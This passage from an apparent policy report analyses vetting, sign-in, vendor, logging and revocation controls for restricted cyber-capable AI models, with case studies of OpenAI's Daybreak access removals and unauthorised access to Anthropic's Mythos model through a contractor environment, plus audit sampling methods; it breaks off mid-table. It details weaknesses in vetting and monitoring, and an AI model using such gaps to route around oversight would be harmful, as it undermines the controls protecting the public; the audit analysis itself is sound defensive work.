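### The Daybreak Blue removals of August 2026

When OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers on 10 August, it also announced plans to strengthen the barriers against unauthorised users joining, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Around 19 August, approved users began to report on OpenAI's developer forum that their access had disappeared. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user reported passing verification on 11 August, another had held access for more than a month, and a third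 had lost it after a day. Several said they had received no notice, and the application page invited them to start again.

Someone replying on OpenAI's behalf then said that "a limited set" of users had lost access because of a technical issue and would need to verify again. OpenAI emailed them instructions, but some who followed them failed verification. One user reported being found ineligible three times, after which the site no longer let them start the process. Another claimed that OpenAI's system recorded a failure even when Persona's identity check had succeeded.

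The user who had access for more than a month gave the fullest account, in that thread and in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). OpenAI's support staff confirmed that the technical issue had caused the loss of access and told the user to reapply. The user did so and received OpenAI's combined message about an unverified identity or an ineligible account. Support then said it could not restore the earlier result or change the new one, which it called a "definitive eligibility result".

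These are unverified accounts from people with a grievance, and one post was repeated, so counting posts would overstate the number of people affected. But OpenAI had confirmed the central facts on its help page by 20 August. It said it would review new applications under "current eligibility requirements", with no guarantee of restored access.

OpenAI gave two slightly different descriptions of what happened. In the forum reply, it attributed the lost access to the technical issue, as though a fault had switched off valid accounts. On the help page, it described a corrected verification process, which suggests instead that a fault had let people in without a proper check.

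If the fault had admitted people who never qualified, OpenAI was right to remove them and to refuse them again. If they had qualified all along and the new check was faulty, OpenAI refused legitimate researchers twice. Both decisions may also have been correct because the rules had changed in between. OpenAI was revising its account-security rules that summer, and it moved the deadline for individual users to set up a hardware key from 1 September to 1 October.

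An auditor with access to the records could tell these cases apart. For each affected account, the auditor would apply the original rules to the original evidence. If the evidence failed, the first approval was a false approval. If it passed, the auditor would apply the new rules to the evidence from the second application. If that evidence also passed, the second result was a false refusal. If it failed, that would suggest that the rules or circumstances had changed. This works only if OpenAI kept the evidence, the result of each check and the version of the rules it used.

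OpenAI's support staff can't explain a result or override one. There is a good security reason to prevent overrides, because an attacker who could talk a support agent into granting access would not need to defeat the identity check. But someone at OpenAI must be able to correct a wrong result, and the affected users had no clear way to reach that person. OpenAI did invite people who had trouble reapplying to reply to its email, but several users on the forum said they were still waiting for an answer.

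### Four older gates

Other industries have been deciding for decades whom to trust with things that can do harm. Banks must identify their customers and understand why they want an account. In the United States, the select agent program controls who may handle dangerous pathogens and toxins. Synthetic DNA companies screen both orders and customers, and exporters of sensitive goods check who will use the goods and for what purpose.

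| Gate | Who sets the criteria | Who checks applicants | What a refused applicant can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank customer due diligence | Legislatures and financial regulators | The bank, under a regulator's supervision | Varies by country; in the EU, complain about refusal of a basic account |
| US select agent program | Congress and the health and agriculture departments | The FBI, plus the laboratory for the most dangerous agents | Appeal in writing to the responsible department |
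| DNA synthesis screening | Mainly government guidance and industry agreements | The company selling the DNA | Ask the company to reconsider, or order elsewhere |
| US export control | The government | The exporter, and the government when a licence is needed | Answer a proposed denial of a licence, then appeal |

Companies running trusted-access programs set the criteria, check the applicants and handle any complaints themselves. DNA synthesis has the most similar arrangement, although its companies work from shared outside guidance.

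The US Treasury's 2016 due diligence rule requires banks to identify the people who own or control a company, generally anyone with at least 25% of the equity and one person who manages it. An AI company could do the same for Red applicants, since a front company can be genuinely registered. Banks must also understand the purpose of an account and watch for activity that doesn't fit it. AI companies can similarly compare a customer's prompts with its approved use.

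Banks' secrecy is less suitable for trusted-access programs. A US bank that reports suspicious activity to the authorities must not tell the customer about the report, because doing so could ruin an investigation. That reason doesn't justify withholding an explanation from an applicant who sent an unreadable photo of their licence. EU banks are also subject to anti-money-laundering rules, but they must give anyone refused a basic account the specific reason, unless disclosure would conflict with those rules, national security or public policy.

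The select agent program relies on a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks each person against disqualifying conditions set by law. These include having been convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison and being a fugitive from justice. Approval lasts at most three years. Laboratories must also judge whether their employees are suitable to work with the most dangerous agents.

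An AI company could adopt the expiry date, the written list, and the division of labour in which an outside body checks the records and an employer who knows the person judges their conduct. To copy the FBI check, it would need a law giving it access to the same records. Some of the disqualifying conditions, such as a past commitment to a mental institution, would also be hard to defend for software access.

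DNA synthesis companies check a customer's identity and purpose more closely when the ordered sequence resembles part of a dangerous pathogen. An AI company could likewise ask for evidence of authorisation when an approved user first requests a working exploit, instead of deciding everything at admission. Identifying risky requests is harder for an AI company, however, because a DNA company can compare an order with known pathogen genomes, while no comparable catalogue separates dangerous cyber requests from ordinary ones. A customer refused by one company can also try another, which weakens screening in both industries.

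Export control deals most directly with diversion, where an acceptable buyer passes goods to an unacceptable one. Exporters must consider the final user and watch for warning signs, such as a buyer who knows little about the product. Anthropic's questions about an organisation's legal environment and ultimate customers follow the same reasoning. Rules based on country are easy to apply but crude when the applicant is one researcher whose government is hostile. AI companies may need such rules less than exporters do, because they can usually monitor use and cut off access, while an exporter cannot recall a machine.

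The US licensing procedure also shows that a government can protect national security and still give applicants some explanation. Before denying a licence, the Commerce Department tells the exporter the legal basis for the denial and, as far as security and foreign policy allow, the specific considerations behind it. The exporter then has 20 days to respond. This is probably the rule from the four gates most worth copying for organisations that apply to the upper tiers.

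### Safety frameworks as audit criteria

Both companies have published frameworks that set out how they will manage the most serious risks from their models. An auditor could hold them to these commitments without inventing a standard.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, recognises trust-based access as a possible safeguard. OpenAI can rely on it by claiming that the people who get access will not use the model in ways that risk severe harm. This claim is a nearly ideal starting point for an audit because it concerns the applicants themselves. It is also stronger than the claim on the application page for Trusted Access for Cyber, where OpenAI claims only a substantial reduction in risk.

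The framework's threshold is hard to audit. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No auditor could sample enough admissions to measure the chance of an event that rare. An auditor could measure how often OpenAI approves people who don't meet its rules, but the framework sets no maximum for that rate.

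Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained a more useful passage. Version 2.2, from May 2025, required Anthropic to establish criteria for giving trusted users a model with reduced safeguards, and to show that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and log retention, would provide an equivalent level of assurance. An auditor could ask for the written criteria and the demonstration. If either were missing, Anthropic would have failed the requirement.

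Even this passage was an imperfect fit, because it belonged to a safety standard that Anthropic had activated over chemical and biological weapons. The policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for them. The word "equivalent" was also loose, since the policy gave no way to compare a filter that blocks a percentage of harmful requests with a vetting process that rejects a percentage of harmful people. Anthropic has since replaced that version with 3.0, a thorough rewrite that relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. An auditor would now look in those documents for specific promises about vetting.

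The frameworks can therefore require good vetting but can't specify how good it must be. The companies would have to specify that, as in these examples.

| Published wording | Why an auditor cannot test it | A version that an auditor could test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | No limit on wrong approvals | No more than a stated share of Red approvals fail the written rules on re-examination |
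| OpenAI: "legitimate, defensive, and authorized" use | No evidence specified | Each Red file contains proof of authority over the systems the customer will test |
| Anthropic: "a more cautious approach" to some customers | No extra step specified | A second reviewer records reasons whenever such customers provide more than half of revenue |
| Anthropic: registration at least one year old | Already testable | Unchanged |

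A reviewer who must follow a precise checklist may reject an excellent researcher with an unusual career, or admit a well-prepared impostor who meets every requirement. The companies should leave reviewers some discretion, but reviewers could record why they departed from a rule so that an auditor can examine the exceptions. Statistical tests of refusal rates, which a later section covers, could show whether reviewers use that discretion evenly.

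### Automated decisions and the right to contest them

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

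OpenAI does not disclose how much of its decision on individuals is automated. It says that applications are subject to review, but the August users described a sequence of automatic results that no employee they reached could change. Article 22 might still apply even if a person gives the final approval. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score could itself be the decision if a lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, Persona's result could count as the decision if OpenAI normally follows it.

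It is less certain whether a refusal is significant enough. The regulation's preamble gives online credit applications and electronic recruiting as examples. OpenAI could argue that a refused applicant keeps an ordinary ChatGPT account and loses only an optional feature. That argument is fairly persuasive for a hobbyist, but much weaker for a researcher who earns a living from bug bounties and competes against people with access. It is weaker still when the company withdraws access that someone already relies on.

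If Article 22 applies, a support desk that cannot override or explain a result would not satisfy it. OpenAI would need to offer review by a person with the authority and information to change the outcome. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days and recommends this when they have stronger evidence. Reapplying helps if the first application was incomplete, but it offers little to someone who believes the reviewer misread good evidence. Selfie checks face tighter limits, because the GDPR in most cases requires explicit consent for automated decisions that use biometric data.

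The GDPR protects individuals, so a company that Anthropic turns down for Red Team Access cannot invoke Article 22 on its own behalf. The regulation also does little for a researcher in a country such as Brazil or India who deals with an AI company's US entity, although that researcher may have rights under local law.

### How much to tell a refused applicant

The companies' strongest argument for secrecy is that explaining a refusal also helps impostors. A fraudster who learns that an application failed because the business registration was only eight months old can wait four months or buy an older company. Repeated applications make this easier, because someone who changes one detail at a time can learn the rules from the results. With a seven-day wait between applications, one applicant could make about 50 attempts a year. Governments or other companies may also have provided some of the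 evidence in confidence.

Refused applicants reply that they cannot correct an error they cannot see. The weight of this objection depends on how many of them are genuine. In the earlier worked example, where 1% of applicants were impostors, roughly 94% of the people the identity check rejected were genuine. If 10% had been impostors, about 59% of those rejected would still have been genuine. These numbers are illustrative and cover only the identity stage, but they are a reason not to treat refusal as evidence of bad intent.

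Secrecy is most useful for signals that an impostor can easily change, such as the device settings that trigger a fraud warning, and adds little for requirements that are about as hard to fake as to meet. Anthropic can say publicly that it accepts a testing accreditation because a fraudster who knows this still has to get one. The age of the eight-month-old company falls in between, since buying an older company takes money but little skill.

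A company could therefore give each refused applicant a general reason without revealing the checks behind it. It might say that it could not confirm the person's identity, that the evidence of security work was insufficient, that the region was ineligible, or that the proposed work fell outside the program. OpenAI's message combined two reasons, so the August users could not tell whether to find a better document or give up. An impostor would have learned very little if OpenAI had separated them.

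In some cases even a general reason would reveal too much, for instance when an intelligence agency had warned the company about an applicant. EU law already addresses a similar conflict. In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to a meaningful explanation of how an automated decision used their data. If a company claims that the explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. In trusted-access programs, an auditor could do part of this work by reading the full file and checking that the company had a real reason to refuse. But an auditor who samples a few hundred files will never see most refusals, so each company would still need its own reviewer who can reopen a case and reverse the decision.

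## Controlling accounts, vendors and revocation after approval

AI companies depend partly on others to keep access with the people who were approved and to end it when it should end. Customers choose which employees get access, and contractors and cloud providers have systems that can also reach the models. Much of the evidence an auditor needs is therefore outside the AI company.

### How members sign in

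Individual Daybreak members sign in with passkeys, which are pairs of cryptographic keys that replace a password. The member's device keeps the private key and uses it to sign a fresh challenge from OpenAI, which checks the signature with the matching public key. A passkey works only on the site it was created for, so a fake login page collects nothing that an attacker can reuse.

OpenAI requires each individual member to keep at least one passkey on a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard. The private key must never leave the device, which rules out passkeys that a phone or password manager copies elsewhere. When the member registers the security key, it sends signed information about its model, called an attestation, so that OpenAI can identify the hardware. The TrustKey T110 and T120 are currently ineligible.

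According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, from 1 June 2026 individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models had to turn on the stronger login settings of that name. Existing members had until the postponed deadline of 1 October to add a hardware key, so an auditor should not count it as a violation if one of their accounts had no key in mid-September.

A hardware key proves that someone has the device, but a member can still lend it to a friend. Members also need a second sign-in method, which can be an ordinary passkey, and an auditor should check whether that weaker passkey also opens Daybreak. The auditor should check account recovery too. A member who loses every key can use a saved recovery code, and OpenAI then imposes a 48-hour wait. The wait protects the real owner only if OpenAI warns them during it. Recovery doesn't by itself remove trusted access.

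Organisations can instead attest that their single sign-on, the company login that employees use for many services, resists phishing. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires single sign-on wherever an organisation uses Daybreak Red. An approved organisation still has no access until an administrator switches Daybreak on. For ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the administrator assigns roles to employees. For the API, an owner enables Daybreak for particular projects, each with its own keys. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from network addresses on an agreed list.

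An auditor should test what each sampled user can actually do, because a role or tier name may understate it. An employee may hold several roles, and OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains that a user has a permission if any one role grants it, even if another denies it. GPT-6 Astra normally keeps its standard safeguards under the Daybreak Blue tier, but OpenAI now reduces the model's refusals for Blue users whose organisation has approval for Red.

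API keys are a bigger problem because software uses them with no person present. A key identifies a project, and anyone who copies it can send requests as that project unless another control, such as the address list, stops them. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that checks on computing customers developed around large, identifiable clients running long jobs, and that nobody has worked out how to apply them to huge numbers of small, automated requests.

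### Access through a cloud provider

Organisations can also reach both Daybreak tiers through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts other companies' models. The customer first enrols with OpenAI and then, as AWS explains, requests access again through its AWS account team.

After OpenAI approves an organisation, the customer's AWS permission settings determine which employees can use the model, and AWS CloudTrail logs their access. AWS keeps traffic for up to 30 days if its abuse filters flag it, and does not require customers to share their data with OpenAI (AWS, 2026). AWS and the customer therefore hold most of the evidence about what happens after approval.

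An audit of OpenAI's records alone could confirm the enrolment but might not show who used the access. The auditor would need AWS's cooperation, and would also have to establish how quickly AWS cuts off a customer after OpenAI withdraws approval.

### What the enterprise terms allow

OpenAI adds an addendum to its ordinary contract with organisations that join the program. The table covers the clauses that matter most for an audit, as OpenAI published them in August 2026.

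| Clause | Effect | What an auditor could request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Giving false answers, or failing to report that an answer has changed, is a material breach | Change notices, compared with public records about the customers |
| Approved use | Only the customer's own personnel may use the access, for authorised security work | The purpose on file for each customer |
| Approved credentials | The customer may not share its organisation ID, API keys or approved user IDs, or sell access, without written consent | Every active credential, matched to an approval |
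| Notice of misuse | The customer must tell OpenAI immediately if it reasonably suspects unauthorised use | Each notice, with the dates of suspicion and report |
| Discretion | OpenAI may suspend access without a refund, demand more documents or add conditions | The reason and date for each suspension |
| Indemnity | The customer pays third-party claims caused by use that breaks the addendum | Claims and their outcomes |

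The credentials clause is the most useful of these because it refers to specific user IDs that OpenAI has approved. An auditor can compare those IDs with the employees given a Daybreak role by their administrators. Any employee who has the role but whose ID is not approved has access that OpenAI may never have agreed to.

The discretion clause is hard to audit because it lets OpenAI take any action it "deems necessary", so almost no suspension could violate it. The ordinary contract has firmer criteria. In its May 2025 version, OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to warn customers before suspending them, to keep the suspension narrow and to restore service promptly once the customer has fixed the problem.

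The indemnity may discourage honest reporting. The ordinary contract caps most liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, but the addendum removes the limits on the customer's liability. A firm that discovers a former employee using its access must report this immediately, and the report may give OpenAI evidence for an unlimited claim. Staying silent is also a breach, but OpenAI might never discover it. An auditor should therefore not take a near absence of notices from hundreds of customers as proof that nothing went wrong.

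The addendum does not give outside auditors the right to examine a customer's controls. OpenAI can demand "additional documentation or assurances" and could use that right to require an independent report, but an auditor would have to persuade it to do so. Large customers may have negotiated different terms, and customers on Bedrock sign a separate agreement, so an auditor would need to see the actual contracts.

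OpenAI already imposes an audit clause on its subcontractors. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) allows OpenAI "or its designated auditor" to inspect a subcontractor's documents, evidence and facilities during the contract and for a year afterwards. Applying the same clause to Daybreak Red customers would be a modest change, although many would resist letting an outsider inspect the systems they use to find their own weaknesses.

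### The Mythos Preview incident

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The company said it had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Press reports did not identify the vendor.

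The rest comes from Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The users reportedly belonged to a private online group that looks for unreleased models, and someone working for an Anthropic contractor appears to have helped them. The users gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is fairly strong evidence that they had access. The evidence that they were merely curious is their own account of their motives, which is much weaker.

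Nothing in these reports suggests that any of the users applied to Project Glasswing, so the incident did not test Anthropic's checks on applicants, which the users bypassed. An auditor could have re-examined every Glasswing application, found no mistakes and still missed the only known group of unauthorised users.

An audit should therefore start by listing every account, key and environment that can send the model a request, including those of employees and contractors. The auditor would then match each one to an approval or another documented reason, and any without a match would need an explanation. The company should be able to produce this list quickly, and failure to do so would be a serious finding.

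It is also unclear whether Anthropic detected the incident on its own. If Bloomberg's dates are right, the group had access for two weeks before the report appeared. Anthropic's statement refers to "a report claiming" the access, which suggests the company may have learned of it from journalists, though it could have noticed earlier and said nothing.

OpenAI's rules for subcontractors, last updated two months after the incident, are an example of stricter vendor control. A subcontractor must name everyone who will have access at least 15 days before work starts and update the list within 24 hours of a change. It must review access every quarter and may not pass access to another firm without OpenAI's written approval. It must also verify its workers' identities at IAL3, the highest NIST level, or an equivalent that OpenAI accepts. The published checks on individual Daybreak members are far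 less strict and most resemble IAL1. The subcontractor rules cover professional services, so an auditor should ask whether equally strict rules apply to every contractor that can reach a restricted model.

### What existing certificates cover

Companies often answer questions about access control with a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the firm also tests how the controls worked over a period, often six to 12 months, and lists the failures it found. The security criteria require the company to authorise users before issuing credentials, limit their access to what their roles need and remove access that is no longer justified.

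Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company assesses its risks, chooses controls to address them and regularly reviews the results. The standard's list of possible controls covers access rights, authentication, suppliers and logging. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks in between. It does not show how many access records the certifier examined or how many were wrong.

Under both schemes, the company largely decides which systems and services the examination covers. A SOC 2 auditor could correctly find that OpenAI removes departing employees' server access on time without reviewing any Daybreak applications.

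A SOC 2 report can leave out a vendor's controls through a "carve-out". The company's description still mentions the service the vendor provides, but the auditor looks only at how the company supervises the vendor. Under the alternative, the inclusive method, the auditor also tests the vendor's controls.

Carve-outs are common and often reasonable, since a large cloud provider usually has its own report. They are more worrying when the vendor is a small contractor with no report. If a company carved out a contractor's environment like the one in the Mythos incident, outsiders could use the model there without affecting the auditor's opinion. Similarly, if OpenAI's report carves out Persona, an identity vendor, an auditor would need Persona's report as well.

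According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, its SOC 2 Type 2 report covers the API and ChatGPT Enterprise, Team and Edu. Organisations use Daybreak through some of these products, so the report probably covers some of the login and logging systems that Daybreak relies on. The list does not include personal ChatGPT plans or mention trusted access. OpenAI also warns in its standard contract that beta services have not received the same auditing. An auditor should ask whether that exception covers any cyber model, especially GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose technical name ends in "preview".

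The report most likely covers some of the systems behind Daybreak but not the decisions about who gets access. Someone with the full report could check this by reading its system description and its list of carved-out vendors. Customers under the ordinary contract can request a copy once a year, but they must keep it confidential.

### Usage logs as evidence

Access logs record which account used which model, when and from where. They can show that an account was in use from two continents at once, or that a key was still active after its owner had left. Content logs hold the prompts and responses, which an auditor needs to judge whether a customer stayed within its approved use.

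Zero data retention removes the content logs, because OpenAI does not keep an eligible API customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing a request, apart from images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Customers approved for Daybreak must request this arrangement separately. They have good reason to, because a defender's prompts may describe unfixed flaws, and a store of such prompts would be an attractive target.

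Some attacks are visible only across many requests, each of which looks like ordinary research. To detect them, OpenAI uses Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The content stays on the customer's systems or, in a planned version, on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer holds. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI generally requires this system for API projects that combine GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

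This may work well for catching misuse, but it makes the result hard to audit. An auditor at OpenAI would see that an alert occurred and could check how OpenAI responded, but could not tell whether the alert was correct or whether the system had missed something worse. The content needed to check this belongs to the customer, who may be the one misusing the model.

Anthropic, by contrast, first planned to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It called this retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", but has since moved to soften the rule for some enterprise customers.

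Even 30 days of retention is short for an audit, because an auditor who visits once a year would find prompts from only about 8% of the year. In a case with the timing of the Mythos incident, the first day's prompts would have been available until 7 May, long enough for an investigator who started when Bloomberg published but not for a yearly audit. Auditors could instead take small samples throughout the year, and companies could preserve the relevant content as soon as they suspect misuse. Access logs are less sensitive than prompts, so companies can keep them for longer. OpenAI requires its subcontractors to keep security logs for at least a year, which would also be a sensible minimum for trusted access.

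Auditors may have the least evidence about the riskiest access. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that zero data retention has never applied to personal ChatGPT plans. An individual with Daybreak Blue on such a plan may therefore leave an auditor more evidence than a company using GPT-6 Cyber.

### Ending access

Some reasons for revocation are easy for OpenAI to detect. Individuals can lose access if they turn off Advanced Account Security, remove their last qualifying hardware key or leave an eligible plan. Correcting the problem does not automatically restore access, and people who lost access over account security must repeat the identity check. An auditor can test these rules by comparing approvals with account settings.

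Someone has to notice the other reasons for revoking access, such as a false answer on an application, a suspicious pattern of requests or an employee's departure. The total delay is the time it takes to notice the reason, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. OpenAI's settings take about 10 minutes to change for a workspace and 15 for an API project, so noticing and deciding will usually take up most of the delay. The later section on testing explains how an auditor could measure the delay.

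When an engineer leaves a security firm that has Daybreak Red, the firm should disable her company login, which blocks new sign-ins, and end her open sessions. It should also remove her from every role that grants Daybreak, because one remaining role would be enough to keep her Daybreak access. If the firm synchronises its groups with ChatGPT, it has to remove her in its own identity system, as OpenAI's *Managing groups and group managers in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* explains. It also needs to replace any API keys she could have copied, since they work without a login. If it uses Bedrock, it must remove her AWS permissions separately.

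The customer addendum sets no deadline for any of this, but subcontractors must cut off a departing worker's access within one business day, and tell OpenAI within two hours if OpenAI manages the access. OpenAI could reasonably apply the same limits to Red customers. The engineer's new employer should then have to grant her access under its own approval, if it has one.

Old access can also remain active after an organisation reorganises. OpenAI warns that some existing access may continue while a customer moves to the newer project settings, and customers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber can use it through the API until 1 February 2027. An auditor should look for old projects and keys that still work after the customer believes it has moved everything.

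Individual members are harder to track when they change jobs. A researcher approved for Daybreak Blue keeps the same name, face and hardware key after leaving a security firm, so her account doesn't show that the reason for her approval may be gone. She may still qualify, perhaps as a freelancer, and a new job is not evidence of misconduct. The simplest remedy is to have approvals expire unless members confirm their current work and provide new evidence if it has changed. With yearly renewal, an outdated approval would last at most 12 months, and members could keep their access while the company reviewed a renewal submitted on time.

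## How an auditor would test the pipeline

Suppose OpenAI hired an outside firm to audit a year of admissions to Daybreak Red, its attack-testing tier. Before opening any files, the firm would need a claim that evidence could prove wrong. One example, which OpenAI has not made, is that fewer than 1% of the organisations it approved failed to meet its written rules, and that access ended within one business day of OpenAI learning of a reason to end it. The firm and OpenAI would also have to agree on which version of the rules applied on each date, what evidence satisfies each rule, and what counts as an error. If they waited until the results were in, OpenAI could describe any apparent error as an authorised exception.

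### From one case to a year of decisions

The auditor then does a walkthrough, which means following one approved organisation through the pipeline from its application to its latest use of the model. At each step, the employee who does the work shows the auditor how they do it, and the auditor compares this with the written procedure. A walkthrough can reveal a route to approval that the procedure leaves out, such as an urgent request from a sales manager. The auditor should also trace a refused applicant, since refusals may follow a different path.

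The auditor next tests the design of each control, meaning whether it would achieve its purpose if everyone followed it exactly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses radioactive materials, once had a control that would have failed this test. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, describe guidance that gave license examiners 12 criteria for screening new applicants, such as searching for the company online. But an examiner who saw no reason for suspicion could mark a criterion "no" or "not applicable" and skip it. A competent impostor gives no reason for suspicion, so examiners were most likely to skip the checks for the applicants who most needed checking.

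A well-designed control can still fail in practice, so the auditor also tests whether it worked throughout the year. OpenAI disclosed its faulty Daybreak Blue verification process in August 2026, and an auditor who sampled only October's approvals would have missed it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a year's audit would span about three launches. Approvals around each launch deserve extra attention, because reviewers may be handling more applications under new rules.

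Finally, the auditor reports the exceptions, which are the cases where a control did not work as the criteria required. The auditor should first let the company produce any evidence missing from the file. The report should then give the cause and consequence of each exception, not just a total, because a false approval is far more serious than a missing date.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

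Auditors can give two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for instance that OpenAI's controls worked in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work, often mainly interviews and comparisons of figures, and conclude only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the controls had failed. A casual reader could easily mistake this conclusion for a positive opinion.

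The main international standard for this kind of work is *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* (2022), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It covers both reasonable and limited assurance. Reasonable assurance means reducing the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level", according to an older version of the standard reproduced in Masomo Msingi's *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*. Limited assurance tolerates a higher risk.

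An American accounting firm would probably use AT-C 205, the standard that also underlies SOC 2 reports. It covers only reasonable assurance. Limited assurance, which American accountants call a review, has a separate standard. AT-C 205 requires the accountant to ask the company for a written assertion about what the accountant will examine. For trusted access, this step might be as useful as the audit itself, because OpenAI would have to replace its claim that vetting "substantially" reduces risk with one that an accountant could test.

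Neither standard sets how many files to examine or what error rate to tolerate, so an audit report should state both. If serious errors were confined to one region, the auditor could give a qualified opinion that excludes that region. Widespread errors would call for an adverse opinion. If OpenAI withheld essential records, the auditor could decline to give an opinion, which readers should treat as a bad sign.

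Auditors are also better at finding mistakes than deception by the company itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels, covered in the next section, and warns that audits at the lower levels are less likely to detect fraud than honest errors. As one simple precaution, the auditor can choose the sample from system records instead of accepting files the company has picked.

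### What a sample of files can support

If the auditor draws 59 approved files at random and finds no errors, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. At a 5% error rate, each file would have a 95% chance of being correct, so the chance of drawing 59 correct files would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and a higher error rate would make it even smaller. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would need 299 files without an error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is also just under 5%.

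| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Files needed if none has an error | Files needed if one has an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

With one error in 59 files, the auditor could claim only that the error rate is below about 7.8%. They could bring that limit back down to 5% by extending the sample to 93 files, if they found no second error. But they should write this plan down before starting, since anyone who keeps adding files until the result looks acceptable will overstate their confidence.

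Even 299 files may be too few to find rare false approvals. In the earlier example of an identity check, about one in every 620 approved people was an impostor. A sample of 299 would have a 38% chance of including at least one impostor, and the auditor would need about 1,860 files to raise that chance to 95%.

Random sampling across the whole program also works badly when errors are concentrated in a small group. Suppose there are 5,000 approvals, 100 of them for Red, and ten of the Red approvals are false. A random sample of 299 would include about six Red files and have a 54% chance of missing all ten false ones. With so few Red approvals, the auditor should read all 100 Red files. The same arithmetic applies to a country with 100 approvals where, say, the identity vendor cannot search the company register.

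The auditor should therefore divide the approvals by tier and region and sample each group separately. With four groups of 59 files, or 236 in total, each group's result would have a 5% risk of error, so the chance of at least one wrong conclusion could reach about 19%. Sampling 86 files from each group would reduce that chance to about 5%.

An auditor who only reads files will miss applicants who lied convincingly, however large the sample. If the rules require a client contract and the applicant sends a convincing forgery, the reviewer has followed the rules and the file passes. Most of the impostors who got through in the identity-check example had borrowed an identity from its real owner, so their files would contain a genuine document and a matching face. To catch such cases, the auditor has to check with sources outside the file, for example by phoning the client on a number found independently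 or asking a certifying body whether it issued the certificate. This takes much longer than reading a file, so the auditor might do it for every Red customer but only a small random sample of Blue members.

### Applying under an invented identity

In a covert test, the auditor applies under an invented identity, or under a real one with an invented business, and records whether the company grants access. Each of these applications needs a defect that should lead to refusal under the written rules, because otherwise an approval wouldn't show that the company made a mistake. Some eligible people should also apply in the ordinary way, because a company that refused everyone would get a perfect score if all the test applicants were impostors.

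Suppose the company approves three of 30 invented applications. The estimated approval rate is 10%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2.1% to 26.5%, so the company might be stopping nearly all such impostors or letting in a quarter of them. With 30 approvals from 300 applications, the interval would narrow to about 7% to 14%, but that many invented applicants would be expensive to create and easier to notice. Even if the company rejected all 30 applications in the smaller test, the auditor could say with 95% confidence only that the approval rate was below about 9.5%.

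These percentages estimate the chance that someone using the auditor's methods gets in. They don't measure the share of existing members who are impostors, which also depends on how many impostors apply. If 200 people using these methods applied in a year, the company would admit about 20, with the interval giving a range of four to 53.

Real attackers may also be better funded and more patient than the auditor. A crude application that succeeds is strong evidence of a weakness, but one that fails is only weak evidence that the pipeline would stop a careful application. The three approvals would be useful whatever the interval, because the auditor could trace each one to the check that failed.

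### Licences for radioactive materials

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has run several covert tests of the controls on radioactive materials. Three of them, reported in 2007, 2016 and 2022, concerned the licences that buyers in the United States need. Investigators tested whether someone with no legitimate use could obtain material suitable for a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactivity. The International Atomic Energy Agency ranks quantities of such materials from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5.

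| Report | What the investigators did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
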